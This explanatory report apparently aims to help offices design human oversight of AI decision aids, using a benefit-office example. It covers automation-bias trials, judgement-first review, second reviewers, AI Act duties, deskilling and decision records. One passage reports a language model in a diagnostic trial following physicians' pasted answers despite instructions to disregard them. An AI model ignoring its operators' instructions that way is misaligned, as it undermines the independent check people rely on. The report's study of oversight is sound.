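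| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs helped, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much better without its help. Deciding first was not measurably better than waiting 30 seconds, so pausing may matter as much as committing to an answer.

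The table also implies that the forcing designs made people less accurate when the AI was right. Accuracy rose 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong but only one point overall, so it must have fallen about five points when the AI was right. That is a rough estimate, and the fall could be due to chance. If the aid office saw the same changes, caseworkers would get 19 more of the 100 wrongly recommended files right, but 95 more of the 1,900 rightly recommended files wrong. The fall may be smaller there, because caseworkers know the benefit rules better than most people know carbohydrates, but an office that introduces judgement-first review should track false overrides from the first day.

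A later trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders directly, using a much better AI. It gave 70 US physicians an hour for up to six written cases. One group saw a customised GPT-4's diagnosis before answering, and the other answered before seeing it. The AI-first group scored 85% and the judgement-first group 82%. The three-point difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, a difference that is less likely to be due to chance.

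This is weak evidence against judgement-first review. The AI alone scored 87%, compared with 75% for physicians using ordinary reference works, so anything that moved physicians' answers closer to the AI's tended to raise their scores. The trial also included no planted errors, so it did not test whether judging first protects people from wrong advice.

In the study by Everett and colleagues, physicians in the judgement-first group pasted their answers into the AI along with the case, and the AI sometimes followed those answers despite instructions to disregard them. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of judgement-first cases and 3% of AI-first cases. If the aid office uses a language model as its component, the model should produce its recommendation without access to the caseworker's decision.

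People can also record a judgement and then abandon it. The dermatology physicians who used CORA all answered first, yet gave up 17 of 48 right answers when CORA contradicted them. Confidence seems to affect how often people switch. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 participants solved puzzles before seeing an AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, they switched to its answer 81.8% of the time if they had been least confident and 35.9% of the time if they had been most confident. The link between confidence and switching held after the researchers accounted for whether the person and the AI were right. Judging first may therefore do more to protect confident people's answers than correct answers.

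The reason a person changes a decision is also worth recording. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms, saw an AI's assessment and could then revise their ratings. Some did so because the AI had pointed to something they had overlooked, others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. The aid office can tell these reasons apart by asking a caseworker who changes a decision to name the page in the file that changed his mind. If he can't name one, his first decision should stand until somebody else has read the file.

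The easiest way for a reviewer to get around this arrangement is to type "refuse" after ten seconds just to see the recommendation. Requiring a page reference makes that harder, as does checking how long the file was open.

### What the screen shows next

Once the recommendation appears, the screen can help the caseworker judge how far to trust it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Each physician worked on six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

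The design combined a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical tests with a traffic light for each case. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rated their confidence in the recommendation. The light was red if their average rating fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but short of 100%, and green only at 100%.

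Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This figure covers all six cases, so it does not show whether physicians resisted more wrong advice, accepted more right advice, or both. If the whole gain came from the three altered cases, it would be about 15 points on each. The figure also does not separate the effect of the reminder from that of the traffic light.

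The traffic light's task was probably easier in the trial than it would be in real use. A person had altered the recommendations, and another model may detect an alteration more readily than a mistake it would have made itself. In the aid office, three models that all use last year's tax record would all recommend "refuse", producing a green light for a wrong refusal. A plain notice based on something the component ignores, such as "tax record is older than the reported job loss", would work better. Such a notice takes almost no resources to run, but somebody has to know about the fault before writing it.

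*Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several other aids. Showing people the AI's confidence helped them follow its advice when it was right and rely on it less when it was wrong. Reflective questions prompted more critical thought, but people still tended to follow wrong advice.

### Training on real failures

Most training on over-reliance consists of telling people that it exists, and there is little reason to expect this to help much. The physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had 20 hours of AI training, and errors in the AI's advice still lowered their scores. A general warning also gives a caseworker nothing to act on, because it applies equally to all 2,000 files.

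The alternative is to let caseworkers experience the component's failures. They review old files that show the component's recommendation, which is sometimes wrong, and then learn the right answer. In a small laboratory experiment from 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found that people who had encountered rare failures of a decision aid during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though still not as thoroughly as they should have.

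The aid office's training files should include cases in which the evidence is easy to see but hard to interpret. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, annotators caught only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the rules. A caseworker who has refused a newly unemployed applicant in training, and then learned that current income counts, knows to check it. AESIA recommends assessing whether people have absorbed their training on high-risk systems.

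Twenty files take each caseworker ten hours, so training all five takes 50 hours, as long as 100 full reviews. The lessons also go out of date. If the provider fixes the problem with tax records and the new version fails on housing costs, caseworkers will keep checking tax records. If half of the training files contain errors, caseworkers may expect the component to be wrong half the time, so the trainer has to tell them that the real figure is one in twenty.

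### A second reviewer

A second reviewer can either confirm or reject the first caseworker's decision (sequential review) or decide independently after seeing only the file. Sequential review is faster but weaker, because the second reviewer has two answers to defer to, the AI's and the first caseworker's, and each reviewer may rely on the other to be careful.

The benefit of a second reviewer depends on whether the two people miss different errors. Suppose each catches 70 of the 100 wrong recommendations. If their misses are unrelated, together they catch 91. But suppose each catches 95% of the easy half of the errors and 45% of the hard half. Each still catches 70 overall, but together they catch only about 85, because both tend to miss the hard ones. If neither looks beyond the first screen, they miss the same errors and the second review adds nothing.

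A shared cue produces this overlap. Two caseworkers who both see "refuse" next to a genuine tax record have the same reason to stop reading. This may be why teams in the experiments Stein cites were no better than individuals at noticing problems the automation had failed to flag. To keep the second review independent, the office has to hide both the recommendation and the first decision from the second caseworker.

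Review by two caseworkers also needs a rule for when they disagree. The next table assumes two independent caseworkers who each catch 70% of errors and override 3% of correct recommendations.

| Rule | Errors removed | Errors added | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One caseworker decides | 70 | 57 | 13 |
| Override if either wants to | 91 | 112 | −21 |
| Override only if both want to | 49 | 2 | 47 |

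Adding a second caseworker with the power to override makes things worse, because two people also make twice as many false overrides. Requiring both to agree works far better. The second caseworker then needs to read only the 127 files that the first would override, which takes 64 hours instead of 1,000. However, the second caseworker also blocks 21 correct overrides, some of which would have given a family its aid.

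Article 14(5) of the AI Act requires this kind of agreement for remote biometric identification, where at least two people must have "separately verified and confirmed" a match. An identification system compares a person with a whole database, so even an error rate of one in 100,000 yields about ten false matches in a search among a million people. Requiring two confirmations reduces the risk that the police or a security firm will stop the wrong person, but makes them more likely to miss the person they are looking for.

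On a natural reading, "separately" rules out a quick countersignature, but the paragraph does not require the two people to use different evidence. Both may compare the same two photographs, which the system picked out because the faces look alike, and a resemblance that misleads one person may well mislead the other. An identity document or a record of where the person was that day would make the second check more independent.

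### Authority, time and incentives

None of these measures helps a caseworker who is punished or blamed for disagreeing with the system. In the Polish job centres where managers forbade overrides, a judgement-first screen would have recorded the advisers' doubts without changing any jobseeker's category. EDPS notes that people also hold back from overriding because they fear the consequences if the system later turns out to have been right. A caseworker can partly blame the system for a wrong recommendation he accepted, but not for overriding a correct one.

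An office can reduce this difference by examining agreements as often as overrides. If the manager calls in ten overrides a month for discussion, she should also call in ten files on which the caseworker agreed. Overrides should take effect without her prior approval.

Advisers also cannot oversee a system effectively if they have no power to change how it is used. In 2020, the exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in England, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS, the group could not change how the algorithm was applied.

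Volume targets like Robodebt's also discourage disagreement. Suppose the aid office expects 13 files a day, and overriding takes 20 minutes longer than agreeing because the caseworker has to write a justification. A caseworker who overrides three times then finishes two fewer files that day, and so looks slower than one who doesn't find errors. The office can drop the daily target and ask for a short reason of the same length whether the caseworker agrees or disagrees.

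Too little time can also make review frustrating. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Participants wanted to know exactly what their task was and to talk to colleagues. The aid office can allow such conversations once both caseworkers have recorded their decisions.

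The largest experiment on these questions comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each professional made twelve choices, each between two applicants for a job or loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a game about repaying money, and the professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) later presented the results to a wider audience.

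Some professionals decided alone. Others had advice from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. People using the generic AI followed it as readily as others followed the fair one, even though the researchers had told them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Professionals without AI slightly favoured women, while those with the generic AI favoured men. The fair AI reduced gender bias but did not remove nationality bias.

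Gaudeul and colleagues do not call this automation bias. The professionals often ignored both systems, and even when an AI clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, yet they still relied on the AI enough for its discrimination to affect their decisions. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants described themselves as representing their employer, were unwilling to challenge its guidelines and wanted clearer guidance on when to override. The sample is too small to show how common this attitude is, but it suggests that "use your judgement" is a poor instruction. With an instruction such as "Grant if current income is below the limit, whatever the tax record shows", a caseworker would know that the office wants the override.

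### Can the law require awareness?

The professionals in that experiment followed the advice even though they knew about the bias. This casts doubt on how much Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act can achieve by requiring providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of their tendency to over-rely on a system. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) ask who owes this duty and whether anyone can enforce it.

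As worded, the clause binds only the provider, who controls the screen and the manual. Workload, training and the choice of staff can also cause over-reliance, and the aid office controls those. Article 26(2), on the competence and training of overseers, binds deployers but does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the two provisions can plausibly be read together, so that deployers must also enable awareness of the bias as far as they control its causes. No court has settled the question.

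The second dispute is over how much providers must do. A provider could argue that a warning in the manual is enough, since the Act uses the word "enable" and nobody can guarantee what another person keeps in mind. Laux and Ruschemeier disagree because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They argue that a provider who never checks whether the warning works has not met that standard, and that the Act should call for measures that actually reduce over-reliance.

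Their reading makes more sense of the article, but it is difficult to enforce. Awareness is a state of mind, and a single wrong refusal does not prove that the caseworker deferred to the screen, because he may have misread the letter. An authority would need to examine many decisions, or have an expert examine the working conditions and the time spent on each file. It would also have to know which decisions were right. This is often possible for a benefit rule, but not in a hiring example that Laux and Ruschemeier give. Suppose a provider treats a selection rate for women below 80% of the men's rate as unfair, and the system selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The ratio is 75%, but the difference is one person, and the employer may reasonably judge the process fair.

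The clause also addresses only excessive trust in AI. A provider could comply by making overseers suspicious of everything, and in an office where 95% of recommendations are right, that could add more errors than it removes. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards should refer to current research on how people work with AI. They describe testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias as a possible gold standard, but expect little willingness to bear the cost. The European draft standard on human oversight has since included a clause on such testing.

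Good oversight also does not exempt a system from the Act's strictest rules. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), the European Commission's draft guidelines keep a system in the high-risk class even if people take part in its decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier write that an office could meet both AI Act duties and still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR if its staff follow the output in practice.

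Until a court or a standard settles the division of duties, the aid office can set it by contract. The provider would supply a screen that hides the recommendation and records both decisions, and the office would give reviewers the time, training and authority to disagree.

### The aid office's review, redesigned

The office has 650 hours a month. The 2,000 recommendations include 1,100 refusals, about 55 of them wrong, and 900 grants, about 45 of them wrong. Recording a decision and the page it is based on adds about a minute to a full review, bringing it to 31 minutes.

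| Files | Review | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,100 refusals | One caseworker decides before seeing the recommendation | 568 |
| About 102 refusals where that decision differs from the recommendation | A second caseworker decides without seeing either answer | 53 |
| 55 grants picked at random | One caseworker decides before seeing the recommendation | 28 |

The 102 disagreements follow from the earlier assumption that caseworkers working alone decide correctly on 90% of the files that the component gets wrong, and wrongly on 5% of those it gets right. The second caseworker's answer settles each disagreement. The alternative is to let the first caseworker reconsider alone, and the reaction rates from the CORA study give an idea of what might happen in that case.

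| Who settles the disagreement | Wrong refusals corrected | Right refusals overturned | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first caseworker, after seeing the recommendation | 32 | 19 | 13 |
| A second caseworker whose mistakes are unrelated to the first one's | 45 | 3 | 42 |
| A second caseworker who repeats half of the first one's mistakes | 47 | 26 | 21 |

In the last row, the second caseworker corrects slightly more wrong refusals because more of his mistakes fall on files that the first caseworker also got wrong.

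The office gives up most of its control over grants. The alert described earlier would flag about 122 grants, including 36 of the 45 wrong ones, and reviewing them would take 61 hours. At the same reaction rates, this review would prevent about 19 errors a month on balance. The second caseworker prevents 29 more errors than the first alone if their mistakes are unrelated, but only about 7 more if they share half of them. If all errors count equally, the second caseworker could therefore be the worse use of the time.

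The choice depends on how much worse a wrongful refusal is than a wrongful grant. If it counts three times as much, the second caseworker is worth about 37 points, even with the shared mistakes, and the flagged grants are worth about 16. The head of the office can defend the redesign on that basis, but has to accept that about 42 wrongful grants a month go out unread. The random sample will contain about three more each month, too few to reveal a change in that time. Over a year it will contain about 33.

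Almost 96% of the files that reach a caseworker are ones the component recommends refusing, so caseworkers will soon learn to guess the recommendation before they open a file. No change to the screen can fix this weakness in the design. Mixing in more grants would help, but every extra grant takes half an hour that the office doesn't have. The page reference is the best remaining protection, because a caseworker who expects a refusal still has to find the evidence for it.

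The office also has no spare staff time. If one caseworker is ill for a week, it loses about 30 hours and has to drop some second reviews, let refusals wait or stop sampling grants. Skipping the sample is tempting because no applicant will complain, but the sample is the office's only regular check on 900 decisions a month.

The redesign means a somewhat longer wait for the woman who applied in March. The first caseworker writes "grant, page six" and then sees the AI's recommendation, "refuse". A colleague opens the file without knowing either answer, finds the letter on page six and grants the aid. If the colleague missed the letter, the refusal would stand, even though the first caseworker was right.

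## Keeping people able to decide without the system

The redesigned review depends on caseworkers who can read the woman's file and reach the right answer without help. The aid office has these caseworkers because they learned the work before the office bought the component. The office could lose that ability without noticing, since 95% of decisions are right even if caseworkers only confirm what the screen shows.

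### Fading, never learning and not hiring

People can lose a skill they don't use. Suppose that caseworkers working alone would correctly decide 90% of the files the component gets wrong, but only 70% after a year of mostly confirming its recommendations. If they stuck to their own correct answers as often as the physicians who used CORA did, a review of all 2,000 files would catch 58 of the 100 errors before that year and 45 after it.

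A caseworker who joined last year may never have learned to decide cases on his own, because he always saw the system's recommendation before he had formed a view. His results look like everyone else's as long as the recommendations are right. His lack of skill becomes visible when the system fails in a new way, or when the colleague who used to answer his questions retires.

An organisation can also stop hiring people who know the work. If caseworkers stay for ten years on average, an office of five loses one every two years, so after six years without hiring, three have left. The office may then have nobody who can train a newcomer, tell the provider that an update gets a rule wrong, or rebuild the procedure if the contract ends. Bainbridge suspected that automated plants had a similar problem, but nobody seems to have tested this by following an organisation over the years.

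Practice can refresh a faded skill, but a person who never had it needs teaching, and teaching requires somebody who knows the work.

### Colonoscopy with the software switched off

The best-known evidence of fading skills comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for spotting growths in late 2021. After that, the software was on or off depending on the date of the examination. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average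 of 27.6 years of experience. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study can't show that AI caused the drop. The centres carried out almost twice as many examinations in the second period, because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let them take more patients from the waiting list. The drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex, but other differences between the patients may have contributed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect detection. Even with the software on, the rate was 25.3%, below the 28.4% doctors had achieved before they had it. Fading skill, busier doctors or different patients could each explain that.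 The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

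| Doctors | Unaided detection before AI | With AI | Unaided detection afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors' rate was higher after the removal, but the difference almost disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctor had performed each examination, so the trial showed no lasting gain in skill either. Three of these doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, which makes the result for this group less certain. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a moderate loss, but probably not with one as large as the Polish estimate (odds ratio 0.93, 95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12, compared with 0.69 in Poland).

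Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the effect may wear off once doctors stop using AI. That explanation fits less well with *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a study of a centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. Detection in the other rooms did not decline, and doctors with high rates at the start kept improving. However, ordinary learning over the three years could have hidden a loss of skill.

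*Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of fading clinical skill only in the Polish study. An office can't tell from that study whether its own staff will get worse, so it has to measure their skill.

### Programmers who let AI do the learning

A randomised experiment provides better evidence that people learn less when AI does the work that would have taught them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a code library that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

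The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17% difference, and was not measurably faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the skill an overseer needs most. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because its members ran into more errors and had to fix them.

How people used the assistant seems to matter. Four participants who had it write everything finished fastest, averaging 19.5 minutes, but scored only 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. The groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, the keener learners may have asked better questions.

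People took the quiz right after the tasks, so the experiment shows what they failed to learn in an hour, but not what they would know after a year on the job. A caseworker applies the same rules hundreds of times and has more chances to learn them. The finding runs against the commercial interest of Anthropic, where Tamkin works.

### What pilots keep and what they lose

Some skills last longer than others. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, with and without the usual automation. Only two said they ever practised with all the automatic aids off, yet the group's instrument reading and manual control held up fairly well.

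The pilots had more trouble with tasks that required thinking, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position or recognising a failed instrument after the researchers had secretly disabled the warnings. None of them still practised navigating by radio beacon. When they had to, they missed the assigned altitude in 5 of 32 cases, by an average of 4,686 feet. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on the thinking tasks, so attentive supervision may preserve some skill. Nobody had tested these pilots before their years with automation, though, so the study shows that their skills were weak but not that they had declined.

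Casner and colleagues also describe a 1971 experiment in which pilots stopped flying for four months. The pilots kept most of their hand-eye skills but lost much of their ability to recall procedures and recognise abnormal situations. A caseworker's skill is almost entirely this kind of thinking, so she probably needs regular practice even if she once knew the rules well.

The crash of Air France Flight 447 on 1 June 2009 shows what can happen when people have to take over without the necessary skill. According to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), ice crystals had probably blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew's control inputs then destabilised the aircraft. The captain had left the cockpit to two copilots, who did not recover from the stall even though a warning sounded for 54 seconds. All 228 people on board died.

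Neither copilot of Air France Flight 447 had any training in flying the jet by hand at high altitude, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. So although the crash looks like a case of faded skill, more practice of what they already knew might not have helped. In May 2026, a Paris appeals court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter. The court counted inadequate pilot training among the known risks that nobody had addressed in time, according to Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash*. Both companies said they would appeal (Newsday, 2026).

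### Which skills an office can let go

In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that losing a skill is not always harmful, because doctors who search less for polyps may use that attention for something else. They call this "skill reallocation". For example, a doctor might spend more effort on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding which growths matter. In their view, this reallocation becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need when the software is absent or misleading.

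*Training for Obsolescence?* (2025) builds a similar idea into an economic model. In the model, AI replaces the middle range of a skill. Basic knowledge keeps its value because people need it to use and oversee AI, and advanced expertise also keeps its value. This is an assumption of the model, not a finding, and it leaves open how anyone becomes an expert without first passing through the middle range.

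The aid office can decide which skills to keep by asking whether anyone would need each one to notice an error, take over when the system fails, or contest a decision.

| Skill | Notice an error? | Take over? | Contest a decision? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing that a letter contradicts the tax record | Yes | Yes | Yes | Every caseworker practises it |
| Applying the income rules to an unusual household | Yes | Yes | Yes | Every caseworker practises it |
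| Writing reasons that an applicant can challenge | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Every caseworker practises it |
| Working out the exact payment by hand | A rough estimate is enough | No, a spreadsheet can do it | A spreadsheet is enough | Keep the estimate, drop the rest |
| Filing paper forms under the old codes | No | No | No | Drop |

When the woman appeals in June, somebody has to decide her case afresh, and a second opinion from the component would rest on the same outdated tax record. The test should therefore include the last question.

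People can easily answer "yes" for every skill they are proud of, so the head of the office should ask for a real case in which the skill mattered or a specific failure that would require it. Past cases alone are not enough, because a rare failure may never have happened in this office.

### Twenty cases a month

Suppose each of the five caseworkers decides 20 cases a month without the component. At half an hour each, the 100 cases take 50 hours, or 7.7% of the office's 650 review hours.

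Nobody has established how many cases are enough. Monthly practice is a cautious guess based on two facts. The Polish drop, if AI caused it, appeared within about three months, and pilots must have practiced within the past six months to fly by instruments, according to Casner and colleagues. The office could set aside one morning a week for each caseworker to decide five cases.

In these cases, unlike in judgement-first review, the caseworker must not see the recommendation even after deciding. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography study in which readers detected less when they expected AI support. The software also has to enforce the rule. In an early pilot by Shen and Tamkin, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and 25% still did in the next pilot despite stricter warnings.

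A new caseworker needs more than 20 cases. He could decide all his files unaided for the first few months and ask a colleague when he has questions, or use an AI system that explains the rules but has no access to the files.

### Live, past and invented cases

The 50 hours can go into current applications, old files or invented ones.

| | Live cases | Past cases | Invented cases |
|---|---|---|---|
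| Right answer | Unknown at first | Known, if an appeal or a careful check settled it | Known |
| Rare faults | Only by chance | The office can select them | The office can include faults that have not happened yet |
| What the time produces | A decision the office needs | Practice only | Practice only, and somebody has to write the case |
| Harm from a mistake | Falls on a real household | None | None |
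| Weakness as a test | The office needs a second opinion to score it | Caseworkers may remember the file | The case contains only what its author thought of |

Using only past cases would take 50 hours away from current applications, almost as many as all the second reviews of refusals (53 hours). Using live cases would take much less extra time, because caseworkers already review every refusal and a random sample of 55 grants.

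The office could therefore give each caseworker 18 live cases, picked at random from all 2,000 applications, and two past cases with known faults. The 90 live cases would include about 50 refusals and 40 grants. The ten past cases would take five hours, and second reviews of disputed grants about two more. The office could free these seven hours by cutting its grant sample from 55 to 41. Over a year, the smaller sample would contain about 25 wrong grants instead of 33.

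### Measuring decline

The live cases also give the office a baseline for caseworkers' unaided accuracy. When an unaided decision differs from the stored recommendation, the software sends the case to a second caseworker, as in the redesigned review. If the first caseworker and the component make the same mistake, nobody notices. On the office's assumed figures, this happens about once in 200 cases, so the baseline will be slightly too high.

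On those figures, caseworkers working alone are right about 95% of the time. With 90 live cases a month, chance can move the monthly result by four or five percentage points in either direction. Over a full year of 1,080 cases, the margin of error is about 1.3 points, so the office could detect a fall from 95% to 92% from one year to the next, but not from one month to the next. For one caseworker's 216 cases a year, the margin is about three points, which is too wide for ranking colleagues.

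Van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing performance with AI and performance without it as separate indicators. The office should also record its workload and mix of applications, because changes in both made the Polish result hard to interpret. Long-serving staff need more practice if their accuracy falls, and the office has to improve its training if new staff are less accurate from the start.

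### Who pays, and who bears the risk

Reviewing every application in full would take 1,000 hours a month, so the component saves the office 350 hours. Fifty hours of practice use up a seventh of that saving. If unaided work is slower, at 40 minutes per case for example, the same practice would take 67 hours and use up more of the saving.

Practice on unaided cases adds to this month's backlog, while its benefit comes years later and perhaps under a different manager, so an office under pressure will be tempted to cut it first. The head of the office can make this harder by including the practice hours in the cost of the component when the office buys it. Unaided cases should not count towards any speed target, or the practice will make caseworkers' results look worse.

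Applicants may also get worse decisions when caseworkers work without the component, if its decisions are better than those a caseworker makes alone. During the same months, Polish doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients examined with the software on and 22.4% of those examined with it off. In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori leave open whether withholding AI harms patients, because randomised trials have found a benefit from AI and many observational studies have not. Patients did not individually consent to having the software on or off, because the ethics approval had waived consent and both kinds of examination were routine care.

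At an error rate of 5%, the component is about as accurate as the caseworkers, so unaided decisions would harm few applicants on balance. If its error rate fell to 0.5%, caseworkers deciding the 90 live cases unaided would make about four more wrong decisions a month than the component would. Comparing each decision with the stored recommendation protects applicants in this case too, if it is done before any letter goes out. A second caseworker whose mistakes are unrelated to the first one's would correct nearly all of the extra errors, with a short delay. For applicants who cannot wait, such as those with an eviction notice, the office should show caseworkers the recommendation and have them practise on past cases instead.

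Doctors cannot easily copy this arrangement. If the software finds a growth in a recording after the patient has gone home, somebody has to repeat the examination.

### When the component is down

An outage creates the same backlog as a deliberate halt, about 35 applications each working day. That assumes the caseworkers can fully review the other 65, and a drill twice a year would show whether they can. The day after a one-day drill, the component can process the 35 left over, but about 19 of them will be refusals, which together need ten hours of review. Each caseworker decides 13 cases during the drill, and these can count towards the month's 20.

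The drill should also take away some of the information caseworkers normally have. On Flight 447, the fault that disconnected the autopilot also left the crew without reliable airspeed readings. Similarly, if the tax database fails, the component stops and the caseworkers lose the tax record as well. They then need to know which other documents prove income and how much they may grant provisionally.

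A two-week outage would leave 350 applications waiting. The outage plan should state how large the backlog must be before the head of the office asks for help, and whom to ask. Neighbouring offices are the obvious choice, unless they use the same component and have also stopped hiring people who can do the work without it.

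## Recording decisions so that they can be reconstructed

When the woman appeals in June, a caseworker who has kept in practice can decide her case again from the beginning. The office also has to find out what went wrong in March and whether the same thing happened to other families. Nobody will remember one file among 6,000, so the office needs a record that the software stored at the time.

### What a record has to answer

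A decision record should answer six questions:

1. What data did the component use?
2. Which version of it ran, and under which settings?
3. What did it produce?
4. What did the overseer see?
5. What did the overseer do, and why?
6. What happened afterwards?

Phiri (2026) writes in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on a European Commission forum, that many organisations can prove that somebody overrode a system but not the circumstances. Phiri's example is a clinician who overrides a confident AI recommendation. Six months later, the hospital may be unable to show what was on the screen or whether the clinician could still have intervened. Phiri gives no figures, so it is unclear how common this is. Royce Priem pointed out in a reply that these two facts exist only at the moment of the decision. An office that didn't record what was on the screen can't look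 it up later, as it could a model version.

Suppose the woman's application went through the redesigned review on 12 March, and the refusal stood because the second caseworker missed the dismissal letter. A complete record would look like this (the amounts are invented):

| Field | Entry | What the office loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | Income €29,400, household of three, recent job loss reported | Nobody can tell whether the component had the wrong data or misused the right data |
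| Source of the data | Tax database, last year's record, retrieved 12 March, 09:58 | The income looks current, and the office can't find other refusals with the same fault |
| Version and settings | Component 4.2, benefit rules of 1 January, income limit €24,000 | The provider can't tell whether an update caused the fault |
| Output | "Refuse", with "income above limit" on the screen | An error by the component looks like an error by a caseworker |
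| First caseworker's screen | All nine pages, no recommendation until 10:35 | Nobody can show that he decided before he saw the recommendation |
| First caseworker's decision | 10:35: "grant, page 6", unchanged after he saw the recommendation | The office loses the pointer to the letter |
| Second caseworker's screen | The same file without either answer; she opened pages 1 to 5 | She seems to have read the letter and dismissed it |
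| Second caseworker's decision | 14:41: "refuse, page 2" | Nobody can see that she relied on the tax record |
| Power to intervene | Both could grant; the letter was due out at noon on 13 March | A caseworker may take the blame for something she couldn't change |
| Final decision | Refuse, because the second caseworker settles disagreements | It is unclear whose answer counted |
| Effects | Letter sent 13 March, 12:00, with a copy to the housing authority | The office can't undo all the consequences |
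| Later events | Appeal on 9 June, grant on 16 June, arrears paid | The case counts as a correct refusal in the error figures |

This record lists the pages each caseworker opened, so the legal officer can see within minutes that the second caseworker never opened page six. Without that list, he would probably conclude that she had misread the letter and send her on a course about the income rules.

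The page number is a very short reason. Mototsugu Shiraki, another participant in the forum discussion, wants the record to include the question, what the person was trying to protect, what they had authority to do and how they reached their judgement. If writing this took three minutes per review, the office would spend 63 hours a month on it across its 1,257 reviews. Asking for it only from the second caseworker in the 102 disputed refusals would take about five hours.

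### Keeping the proposal separate from the final action

The software must store the component's recommendation and the person's final action in separate fields, and neither may overwrite the other. Many forms have a single "decision" field that the system fills in and the user can change. If the aid office used one, the 127 overrides in the earlier example would look the same as recommendations that nobody had changed. The office could no longer calculate how many errors its caseworkers correct or introduce.

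An "overridden: yes/no" field doesn't solve this. In the woman's case the component recommended refusal and the office refused, so the field would contain "no", even though one of the two caseworkers had decided to grant the aid. It would also contain "no" if a caseworker had never opened the file.

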